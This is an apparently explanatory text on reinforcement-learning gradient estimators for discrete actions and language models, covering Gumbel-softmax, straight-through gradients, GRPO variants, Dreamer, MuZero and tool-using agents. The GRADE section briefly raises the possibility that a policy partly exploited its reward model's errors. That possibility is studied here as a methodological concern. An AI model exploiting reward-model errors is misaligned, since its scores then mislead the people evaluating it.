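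A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a command is a sequence of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens. Evaluating them all at a billion per second would take 10⁴¹ seconds, which is far longer than the age of the universe (less than 10¹⁸ seconds).

Listing one token at a time is more practical because it requires only 100,000 values at each of the ten positions. But a critic has to estimate those values by predicting the finished command's outcome after each possible token, and the agent will never have tried most of those tokens at that position. The sum is therefore exact only with respect to the critic's estimates.

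### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

When there are too many actions to list, the algorithm has to sample one, and a sampled choice has no useful derivative because a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally changes it to a different action. A relaxation replaces the choice with a continuous mixture of the options.

The most common relaxation is the Gumbel-softmax, which two groups proposed in 2016. The program first draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each option and converts it into noise, gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), which has a Gumbel distribution. It then adds the noise to the logarithm of the option's probability, giving a total zᵢ = log pᵢ + gᵢ. Picking the option with the highest total would be an ordinary random sample, since option i has the highest total with probability exactly pᵢ, as Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) prove in *SofT-GRPO*.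 The relaxation instead takes a softmax of the totals, divided by a temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

As in the reparameterisation trick for normal distributions, the noise doesn't depend on the weights, so y is a differentiable function of the probabilities. For the three buttons, suppose the random numbers are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The totals are −0.61, −0.17 and −1.24, so an ordinary sample would be the second button. The relaxed sample depends on the temperature:

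| Temperature | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the gradient is biased because it describes the reward of a mixture the agent can never carry out. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance. An option's share of the mixture changes with its log-probability at the rate yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ. This rate is almost zero when one option makes up nearly all of the mixture, but it reaches 1/(4τ) when two options split it equally. With only two options, the mixture is a sigmoid like the one in the threshold example, with the same rare but very steep slopes at low temperatures. Designers often start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

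### The straight-through gradient

The straight-through gradient avoids giving the model a mixture as input. The forward pass uses the sampled action, and the backward pass treats it as if it were the list of probabilities. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, implement this in three lines of code, the last of which computes

sample + probs − stop_grad(probs)

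Here "sample" is a list with 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, "probs" lists each action's probability, and "stop_grad" makes automatic differentiation treat its input as a constant. The two copies of the probabilities cancel, so the result equals the sample, but its derivative is that of the probabilities. The same line works with a Gumbel-softmax mixture in place of the probabilities.

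If sᵢ is the slope of the model's predicted reward with respect to input i, the resulting derivative for logit i is pᵢ(sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ). Listing every action gives the same formula, but with the actions' values in place of the slopes. The slope version is correct if the predicted reward is linear in its inputs, because each slope then equals the value of its action. Otherwise it is biased, although its variance is usually low. Hafner and colleagues tried both this method and the score-function gradient in their agent DreamerV2, and chose the score-function gradient for Atari games.

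### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose an agent can leave a switch off (x = 0) or turn it on (x = 1), and the reward is 0 for off and 1 for on. A model trained on this experience might learn either of these functions:

f(x) = x

f(x) = x + 5x(1 − x)

The extra term is zero at both 0 and 1, so both functions fit the data exactly. But at x = 1 their slopes are 1 and −4. After turning the switch on, an agent that follows the first slope becomes more likely to turn it on again, and one that follows the second becomes less likely to.

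In the robot-arm example, random variation in the commands was enough to correct a wrong slope. That doesn't work for the switch, because every experiment gives another data point at 0 or 1. Data on discrete actions don't determine the slope between them. That slope depends on the network's architecture, initial weights and training, none of which has to reflect anything about the switch.

Let p be the probability of turning the switch on. The true average reward is p, so the best policy has p = 1. With the second function, we can calculate where training would settle:

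| Method | p where training settles |
|---|---|
| Listing both actions | 1 |
| Giving the model p itself as the input | 0.6 |
| Straight-through gradient, using the probabilities | 0.6 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.73 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 1 |

Listing both actions works because it uses only the model's predictions at x = 0 and x = 1, which the data determine. If the model receives p as its input, the predicted reward is p + 5p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.8 when p = 0.6, while the real average reward there is 0.6. The straight-through method gives the model only 0 or 1, so its predicted rewards are correct. However, its gradient also leads to p = 0.6, because the model's slope is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 1, and the average slope, 6(1 − p) − 4p, is zero at that point.

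The Gumbel-softmax finds the right answer at a low temperature because the slopes between 0 and 1 must add up to f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both functions. An estimator that samples the whole range can recover this difference, but it needs many samples because few land between the two actions. With the first function, every method in the table goes to p = 1. A relaxation can therefore work well if the network is close to linear between actions, but the designer can't tell whether it is from good predictions for real actions.

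### Where sampling cuts the path in a language model

Training a language model on a reward model seems well suited to the pathwise gradient. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition only appends that token, so there are no dynamics to learn. The reward model is a neural network trained to predict how people judge a response. It is differentiable with respect to its input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens.

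The program samples a token, then looks up its embedding in a table. A slight change in the policy's weights changes the token's probability, but almost always leaves the token, its embedding and the reward unchanged. The sampling step therefore makes the derivative of the reward with respect to the weights zero, even though every other step between them is differentiable.

This is one reason developers use score-function methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview, describes the usual procedure, in which PPO maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant without a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 2,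 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. GRPO then makes every token in the last response more likely, even those that had nothing to do with the high reward, and uses the same coefficient for each. Developers also use score-function methods because they work when the reward comes from an answer-checking program and has no slope.

Evidence also suggests that language models are far from linear between tokens. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models process a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Over nearly a million steps of mathematical reasoning, it compared a 32-billion-parameter model's next prediction after the mixture with its predictions after each of the mixture's two most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the mixture was nearly identical to the one after the top token, and often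 almost completely different from the one after the second. With a mixture of 60 percent and 40 percent, the early layers carried information about both tokens, but the later layers mostly dropped the second.

In the switch example, this would mean a function that is almost flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. The slope at a real token would then be close to zero, however good or bad the alternative was. Wu and colleagues studied next-token predictions rather than reward models, so their result only suggests what a reward model might do.

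### GRADE

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) uses relaxed tokens to restore the gradient path from reward to weights. At each position, the program applies the Gumbel-softmax to the 256 most likely tokens and passes the result to the reward model and to the language model, which uses it to generate the next token. Backpropagation then carries the gradient of the reward through the whole text. A second version, GRADE-STE, uses a straight-through gradient so that both models can receive real tokens in the forward pass.

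The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using up to 64 new tokens. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of weights added to it. The reward model had the same architecture and was trained to classify review sentiment. Each method ran for 250 training steps on one GPU.

| Method | Reward on test prompts | Spread of the gradient | Training time |
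|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax alone | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |

GRADE-STE's reward was 50 percent higher than PPO's and 24 percent higher than REINFORCE's. Without the straight-through gradient, the relaxation did worse than REINFORCE, and its gradients sometimes exploded. Nel suggests that this came from the mismatch between soft tokens in training and real ones in use. The temperature fell only from 2.0 to about 1.8 over the 250 steps, so the soft tokens stayed far from real ones. The relaxation's results also contradict Nel's theoretical claim that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the score-function gradient when the reward is smooth.

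The comparison has other weaknesses. The test used new prompts but the same reward model, so it doesn't show whether another judge would have found the reviews more positive, or whether GRADE-STE partly exploited the reward model's errors. GRADE-STE also moved much further from the original language model than the other methods did. REINFORCE hardly moved, so the learning rate, which was the same for every method, may have been too low for it. The significance tests compared rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently.

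The method also needs more memory than ordinary sampling and a reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary. Differentiating through a reward model can also take longer. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) tried a related method on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. That method trained about 1.6 times faster than a version of GRPO in one setting, but more slowly in the other three.

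### What SofT-GRPO reparameterises

SofT-GRPO uses the same Gumbel-softmax formula, but it doesn't differentiate the reward. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's soft thinking, which is reasoning in mixtures of tokens. While the model works on a maths problem, its next input is a Gumbel-softmax mixture of up to five likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.1. It then writes the answer in ordinary tokens and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

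GRPO needs the probability of each action, and the probability of a mixture of embeddings is hard to define because different combinations of tokens can produce the same vector. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the noisy totals zᵢ as the action. Each is Gumbel noise shifted by log pᵢ, so the density has a simple formula:

log density = Σᵢ [ −(zᵢ − log pᵢ) − exp(−(zᵢ − log pᵢ)) ]

SofT-GRPO reparameterises the sampling of the soft tokens, but it still learns from a score-function gradient. It stores the totals from each attempt and, if the answer was correct, changes the weights to make those totals more likely.

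SofT-GRPO differs from ordinary GRPO in which tokens get credit. Suppose the three buttons from before are tokens, with the same probabilities and random numbers, and the answer is correct with an advantage of 1. Ordinary GRPO raises the logit of the second token, which it sampled, and lowers the other two. By our calculation, SofT-GRPO's derivatives are −0.43, 0.33 and 0.10, so it also raises the third token's logit, because the update gives more credit to tokens that received more noise.

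Zheng and colleagues tested this on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five maths benchmarks. They compared it with GRPO on ordinary tokens:

| Measure | Average gain of SofT-GRPO, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.13 |
| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | 1.80 |
| Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 2.19 |

The gain on a single attempt is negligible. The larger gains with more attempts suggest that the model explores more varied solutions, although the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO with 16 attempts. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, or when they stopped excluding the least likely tokens. They attribute the collapse to mixtures unlike any input in the model's original training, so inputs that fall between tokens can destabilize training even without a gradient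 from the reward.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a small experiment that adapted the method to a chess-playing language model that generates four hidden "thoughts" before naming a move. A straight-through gradient carries the learning signal from the move back to the thoughts. Two settings failed before one ran, with a temperature of 4 and 20 candidate tokens. At the start of that run, 44 percent of the model's moves were legal, compared with 48 percent before the switch to sampled thoughts.

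### Using the reward's slope as a guide

An alternative is to keep the score-function gradient and use the reward model's slope only to decide how much each token should count. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. Their method samples real responses and calculates their advantages as in GRPO. A single backward pass through the reward model then gives the reward's slope with respect to each token's embedding, and a straight-through gradient carries it back to the logits.

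For each position, the method calculates a number d, which measures how much the predicted reward would rise if the sampled token became more likely. With T tokens in the response, an advantage of A and a temperature τ that limits how unequal the weights can be, the weight of each token is

T × softmax(A d / τ)

For example, a response might have three tokens with d equal to 1, 0 and −1. If τ is 1 and the response's advantage is 1, their weights are 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27. An advantage of −1 reverses the order of the weights, so the last token is suppressed most.

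To calculate d, the method predicts the effect of replacing the sampled token with others by extending the slope in a straight line. This prediction can be wrong, as in the two-function problem, where the second function's slope at x = 1 predicts a reward of 5 for x = 0, but the real reward is 0. However, the weights are always positive and average 1, and the sign of the advantage comes from rewards for real responses. A wrong slope can therefore emphasize the wrong token, but it can't change whether a token is encouraged or suppressed.

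Hu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. It had higher average scores than GRPO in all four settings and on all four measures. Three of the measures were public benchmarks that don't use the reward model from training, so exploiting that model's errors is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The slopes must contain some useful information about other tokens, perhaps because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The test was also larger than GRADE's, using a model more than three times the size and a general instruction-following task.

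Other recent methods also use the gradient in limited ways. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses an existing reward model that scores reasoning steps to assign credit to individual tokens, and reports that this raises the best accuracy GRPO reaches on maths problems. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the gradient to propose tokens while a model generates text, without changing the model's weights. A reward model's gradients for individual tokens can be noisy or semantically inconsistent, so the method then selects among the proposals to avoid unlikely or incoherent tokens.

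## World models that help discrete agents without action gradients

In the switch example, the wrong slope doesn't harm an agent that uses the model only to predict what happens when the switch is off or on. Most successful world models for discrete agents work this way. They supply simulated attempts, let the agent search ahead, or give the policy a better description of its situation. None of this requires a derivative with respect to the action.

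### From DreamerV1 to DreamerV3

Danijar Hafner and various co-authors have built four generations of the Dreamer agent. Each learns a world model from images, then trains a policy and a critic on rollouts inside it. The model compresses each image into a state and predicts the next state and reward from that, so it doesn't have to generate an image for every imagined step. The policy's learning rule changed between generations, which helps separate the benefit of having a model from the benefit of differentiating through it.

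*Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019) trained DreamerV1's policy by differentiating the predicted return through 15 steps of the learned dynamics. On 20 control tasks with image inputs, DreamerV1 averaged 823 points out of a possible 1,000 after 5 million steps. The best model-free agent, D4PG, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. D4PG is an improved version of DDPG, so it also follows a pathwise gradient, through its critic. Replacing a score-function gradient with a pathwise one therefore can't by itself explain why DreamerV1 needed only a twentieth of the data.

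PlaNet, an earlier agent, learns the same world model but searches over action sequences without using derivatives, and it averaged 332. Comparing it with DreamerV1 doesn't isolate the gradient's benefit either, because PlaNet ignores rewards beyond its planning horizon, while DreamerV1 estimates them with a critic.

DreamerV2 provides a more direct test. It plays 55 Atari games, in which an action is a combination of joystick direction and button. Its training objective can mix a score-function gradient with a straight-through gradient that passes back through the dynamics. Hafner and colleagues found the score-function gradient substantially better on Atari and the gradient through the dynamics substantially better in continuous control, and the final agent uses only the better one in each case. They also took a slightly earlier version that mixed the two on Atari, and removed one gradient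 at a time:

| Gradient kept | Games improved | Games worsened | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function only | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Straight-through only | 5 | 44 | 6 |

Removing the straight-through gradient made results slightly worse overall, mainly because using both gradients had worked much better on two games. Removing the score-function gradient instead reduced the median score from 1.64 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional player. DQN, a model-free agent from 2015, scores 0.65. The agent still had its world model, but it lost nearly all of its advantage over DQN when the policy had to learn from gradients through that model. The straight-through gradient also passes through the model's own discrete states, so the bias may not come from the actions alone.

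The final DreamerV2, which used the score-function gradient, reached a median score of 2.15 after 200 million frames. Rainbow, a strong model-free agent, reached 1.47 with the same number of frames and about the same training time, ten days on one GPU. A discrete agent can therefore gain a lot from a model without differentiating the model with respect to actions.

Noise in the score-function gradient matters less here because the world model can generate many samples with little compute. DreamerV2 trained on 468 billion imagined states, nearly 10,000 for every input it received from a real game. Each decision is also a single choice from a short list, which avoids the extra noise of controlling many joints at once.

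*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) described the first version of DreamerV3, which kept DreamerV2's division between the two gradients. A later version uses the score-function gradient for both discrete and continuous actions, with 16-step rollouts and a critic. It also divides the returns by their typical range whenever that range exceeds 1. This keeps large rewards from dominating the updates without amplifying noise in tasks where the agent has received little reward so far.

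This version used the same settings for every task and outperformed specialised model-free agents on 18 control tasks with joint readings as input and 20 with images. So a model can also help in continuous control without action gradients. But DreamerV3 changed many things at once, so its scores don't show that the score-function gradient is as good as the pathwise one. SuperMimic's experiment isolates the effect of the estimator much better, since PPO needed 64 times as many imagined steps inside the same model. DreamerV3's tasks are also easier for a score-function gradient, since the 20 image tasks have 1 to 12 action dimensions, while SuperMimic's humanoid has 29.

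DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player has to collect wood, stone and iron and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. None of the model-free agents did, although Hafner and colleagues tuned them for the game. By the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

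### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play alone, whereas its predecessor, DreamerV3, had to play the game to learn it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The agent sees the screen and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. At that rate, a human player takes about 24,000 actions to get a diamond.

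Training has three phases. In the first, a transformer learns to predict the video from the actions. In the second, it also learns to imitate the players and predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a pickaxe. In the third, the policy trains inside the model, whose weights stay fixed.

The learning rule for that last phase, called PMPO, doesn't differentiate the model. For each imagined step, the program compares the return with the critic's prediction. Steps that turned out at least as well as predicted go into a set D⁺, and the others into a set D⁻. Training then minimises

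−(α / |D⁺|) Σ log π(a | s) over D⁺ + ((1 − α) / |D⁻|) Σ log π(a | s) over D⁻ + β × penalty

where |D⁺| is the number of steps in D⁺, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the one that imitates human players. Hafner and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.3. Suppose four imagined steps beat the critic's predictions by 3, 0.5, 0.1 and −2. The first three each get a weight of 1/6 towards becoming more likely, and the last gets a weight of 1/2 towards becoming less likely. The rule ignores how large the differences are, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate the others.

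PMPO uses the returns only to sort the steps, and the gradient passes only through the policy's log-probabilities. The method is therefore related to the score-function gradient, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of how the expected return changes. Not differentiating through the model also saves computation, because Dreamer 4 runs its 1.6-billion-parameter dynamics model four times to generate each frame, and a pathwise gradient would have to pass back through all four runs.

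Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. Four of the agents had the same recordings and the same list of tasks:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Minutes to iron pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 29.1 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% | 31.1 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% | 17.0 |
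| Dreamer 4, with practice in the model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% | 13.3 |

Gemma 3 is Google's general model of images and text. In the third row, an agent that had first learned to predict the game imitated people much better than one that started from scratch, even without imagined rollouts, presumably because prediction had taught the network which features of the scene matter. Practice inside the world model then raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 percent. It also produced the only diamonds, in seven of the 1,000 episodes.

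Dreamer 4 also did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of online video and never made a pickaxe in this test. That comparison is less equal because Dreamer 4 received a list of 25 intermediate goals in the right order during the test, and VPT received none. The imitation agent that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 percent of episodes with goals and 0.1 percent without them, so the list accounts for a large part of Dreamer 4's advantage over VPT.

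Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 aren't directly comparable, even though they obtained diamonds about equally often. Dreamer 3 could practise in the real game and had simpler actions for making tools, but it had no human recordings to learn from.

### MuZero

A discrete agent can also use a model to search ahead. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without receiving the rules. Its network has three parts. The first turns the current observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and how promising each move is.

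Before each real move, MuZero explores a tree of possible futures. Starting from the current state, it follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't yet evaluated. It then predicts that position's value and uses the prediction to update the average value of every move on the way there. In slightly simplified form, the score of a move is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

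Q(a) is the average value found after move a, P(a) is the network's initial probability for it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two moves. It tried the first 12 times, with an average value of 0.5 and an initial probability of 0.6, and the second 4 times, with an average value of 0.4 and an initial probability of 0.4. Their scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so the search tries the second move next, even though the first has a higher average value and initial probability. The formula needs predictions only for real moves, not for mixtures of them.

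The search also improves the policy. If it tried one move 12 times and the other 4 times, training would push the network's probabilities for the two moves towards 0.75 and 0.25. The next search would then start from better guesses.

To train its model, MuZero feeds the moves from a stretch of a recorded game through the network in order. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with how the game went, and the predicted move probabilities with the search results. Backpropagation through every step then adjusts the weights of all three parts of the model. MuZero therefore needs a model that is differentiable with respect to its weights, but it never uses a derivative with respect to a move.

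### What a value-equivalent model leaves out

None of MuZero's training targets requires the hidden state to describe what the board or screen will look like. Christopher Grimm and colleagues named the principle behind such models "value equivalence" in 2020. A model is value equivalent to an environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions v, if

E[ r + γ v(s′) ] is the same in the model as in the environment

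from every state, for every policy and every v in those sets. The model can be wrong about everything else.

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns its reward only for delivering a parcel, and the state after its next move has a value of 10. The move also knocks over a vase, but the model predicts that the vase stays intact. The model still gives the correct discounted value, 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the vase doesn't affect any later reward. If the designer then adds a penalty of 20 for a broken vase, the correct value becomes 0.9 × (10 − 20) = −9, but the model still gives 9.

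Matching a larger set of value functions allows fewer such gaps. One possible v equals 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the vase breaks. A model that matches the environment's expected value for every possible v must therefore get the probability of every next state right. MuZero learns to match only the value of its own play under a single reward.

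This lets a network of limited size concentrate on what affects winning, but it makes the model less useful to a person overseeing the agent. The overseer can see which moves the search favours and what return it predicts, but can't directly see the future the agent is planning for, because the model isn't built to translate its hidden states into images or facts. A separate network could learn to extract facts from the hidden states, but it couldn't recover a side effect that the model never represented. The overseer also can't use the model to check the agent's plans against a new rule about something that didn't matter to the original reward.

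Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct images, so a person can view its imagined futures as video. Reconstructing images also helps performance. When Hafner and colleagues stopped using image errors to train DreamerV2's states, its score on their preferred measure fell from 0.25 to 0.01. Doing the same with reward errors lowered it only to 0.24. Image prediction also lets a model learn from video with no record of the player's actions, whereas MuZero's training targets require moves and rewards. Dreamer 4 needed action labels for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video to reach most of the accuracy it would get with all of them labelled.

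A model trained to predict images can still leave out small objects that matter to the task. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball takes up a single pixel, so leaving it out barely increases the model's training loss. Training a value-equivalent model strongly favors representing the ball and gives no incentive to represent the scenery. An overseer who watches a Dreamer agent's imagined video therefore sees most of the scene, but can't assume that the video shows every small, important object.

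### How much data a model saves

Researchers usually measure the data efficiency of discrete agents on Atari games, but their budgets differ enormously. At 60 frames a second, they correspond to these playing times per game:

| Budget in frames | Playing time | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 ("Atari 100K") | 2 hours | M3, EfficientZero, DreamerV3 |
| 20 million | 4 days | Direct Advantage Estimation |
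| 200 million | 39 days | Rainbow, DreamerV2, DreamerV3 |
| 20 billion | 11 years | Original MuZero |

A world model should help most at the smallest budget, because the agent can keep practising in the model after its two hours are up. *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, later renamed Simulus, that converts images and other observations into discrete tokens and predicts them much as a language model predicts text. It was the first world-model agent without search to reach a human-level median score on Atari 100K, and it did better than people on 13 of the 26 games. Its policy learns entirely from imagined rollouts, using a score-function gradient.

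M3 even turns continuous actions into discrete ones. On robot control tasks, its policy chooses from evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. This is the reverse of a relaxation, since it gives up the derivative with respect to the action so that one method can handle every kind of task. Cohen and colleagues also report the best data efficiency among agents without search on these tasks, and on Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, with a budget of a million steps.

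M3 also uses its model to decide what to explore. Four output networks separately predict the next observation, and the policy receives a bonus for reaching situations in which they disagree. The bonus is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of their average prediction, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two networks predict a wall with certainty and two predict a door with certainty, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the bonus is 1 bit. If all four predict 50–50, the bonus is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random and more data wouldn't help. Since the policy learns to seek the bonus in imagination, it can head for unfamiliar situations in the real game without first finding them by accident.

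M3's claims exclude agents that search, which may be the strongest competitors. Hafner and colleagues report that EfficientZero, which searches with a learned model as MuZero does, had the best result on Atari 100K when they tested DreamerV3. They add that EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied data, so its score isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's.

Some of the larger claims for DreamerV3 need similar care. On DMLab, a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, it outperformed two model-free agents using a tenth of the data, but the designers of those agents hadn't tried to save data. On Atari, it outperformed MuZero with the same 200 million frames and less computing power. Both agents have a world model, so this result compares two ways of building and using one.

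### Evidence from model-free methods

After 50 million frames on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, DreamerV3 matched but did not beat PPG, a well-tuned model-free method. This may be because a fast simulator already supplies plenty of varied experience at that budget, so imagined experience adds less. But DreamerV3 had only one training run per game, so a small difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

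Better value learning can also provide much of a world model's data savings. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) report in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their agent performed about as well as Rainbow on 47 Atari games with a tenth of the data. Their method separates the effects of the agent's choices from those of luck. Suppose a position is worth 4 on average and the agent makes a move worth 5, but an unlucky event then reduces the return to 3. The method credits the move with +1 and the event with −2, so the bad result doesn't count against a good move. It can do this over 16 steps at a time, even for old games that the agent played with a different policy.

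Rainbow is an older and weaker baseline than DreamerV3, and the comparison was uneven. Pan and Schölkopf gave their agent a memory for past observations and a 15-layer network for processing images, instead of DQN's three layers. They also left out games that are especially hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The result shows that an agent can learn from far less data without imagined rollouts, but not how much of the saving comes from the new value estimates.

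The method also uses a model. To work out how lucky an outcome was, the agent has to know what else could have happened, so it learns a small model that predicts several possible next states, in compressed form, and the probability of each. Pan and Schölkopf use this model only to correct the value estimates, and it adds almost no computation. They note that it could also support tree search, but leave that for later work.

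## Tool-using language agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by writing commands or calls that other software carries out. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around the model the harness. It builds the prompt, processes the model's output, calls the tools and tracks the state, in a loop that needs no human guidance between steps. Most of this happens outside the neural network, where backpropagation can't compute gradients.

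Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all log files more than 30 days old. The agent writes

`find logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

and a test then checks that the old files are gone and the recent ones are still there. With a minus sign instead of the plus sign, the same command deletes the recent files and keeps the old ones.

### Where the gradient stops

To train this agent with a pathwise gradient, we would have to differentiate from the test result back to the network's weights. In forward order, the steps are:

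| Step | What happens | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | The network gives "+" a probability of 0.7 and "−" a probability of 0.3 | Passes, because the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights |
| Sampling | The program picks "+" | Stops, because a slightly different probability almost always gives the same token |
| Parsing | The harness extracts the command from the model's text | Stops, because a missing quotation mark can turn a valid call into an error, with nothing in between |
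| Running | The shell starts the program | Stops, because ordinary software takes exact strings and supplies no derivatives |
| Changes to files or accounts | The program removes 12 files | Stops, because a file either exists or doesn't |
| Returned text | The harness adds the output or an error message to the prompt | Stops, because the text arrives as fixed tokens |
| Test | The agent receives 1 or 0 | Stops, because the result is flat except where it jumps |

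A single break removes the whole gradient signal, so repairing one step achieves little. A smoother reward, such as the share of files in the right state, would fix the last row but leave the other five breaks. Relaxed tokens would fix only the sampling step, since the parser still needs a real command.

A half-and-half mixture of the two commands has no defined effect. A language model can compute something from the average of two token embeddings, but a shell receives characters. Averaging the character codes of the signs in "+30" and "-30", which are 43 and 45, gives 44, the code for a comma, and the program rejects ",30" as an invalid argument. Running both commands instead deletes nearly every log. Averaging the folders the two commands leave behind would require half-deleted files.

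The average reward from running each command half the time is well defined, but to find it, the agent has to try both commands in separate copies of the folder.

### One GRPO update

Developers train tool-using language agents with the score-function gradient, often through GRPO or a similar algorithm, because it needs no derivatives from the tools. The update usually covers only the tokens the agent wrote, not the tools' responses.

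Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the log task and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are

success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's number, so even a pointless directory listing in a successful attempt gets 1.73. If a failed attempt correctly chose the plus sign but later deleted a file by mistake, the plus sign still gets −0.58.

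Comparing attempts resolves some of this. If all eight attempts begin with the same command, its two positive and six negative contributions cancel exactly. Suppose five attempts, including both successes, then write "+" and the other three write "−". The plus sign gets a total of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 1.73, and the minus sign gets −1.73, so the update favours the right choice. But this comparison requires several attempts to share the same history. After they diverge, the only direct evidence about a token is the result of the single attempt that contains it.

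Tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, but their probabilities don't change equally. For a sampled token with probability p, the derivative with respect to its logit is the advantage times (1 − p). In a successful attempt, this is 0.52 for a token with a probability of 0.7 and 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. GRPO also limits repeated updates on the same attempts. With a typical limit of 0.2, a token in a successful attempt has no further effect once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was before the updates.

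| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

The case in the last row is wasteful for agents, which may run eight long attempts on real software and learn nothing from them if the task is still too hard.

### Does a language world model restore the gradient?

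Real attempts can also be slow or dangerous. Yang (2026) points out in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that an agent practising in a live user account might move money or do something irreversible. If a reward takes hours to arrive, the policy may have changed so much by then that the old attempt gives an unstable update. Yang recommends practising mainly in a learned world model and using the real world sparingly, to collect data and test the result.

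For a tool-using agent, the world model can be a language world model, which reads the history and the latest command and predicts the text the tool would return. It replaces the outside software and files with a neural network that is differentiable with respect to its input embeddings. However, the agent and the world model both still sample their outputs token by token.

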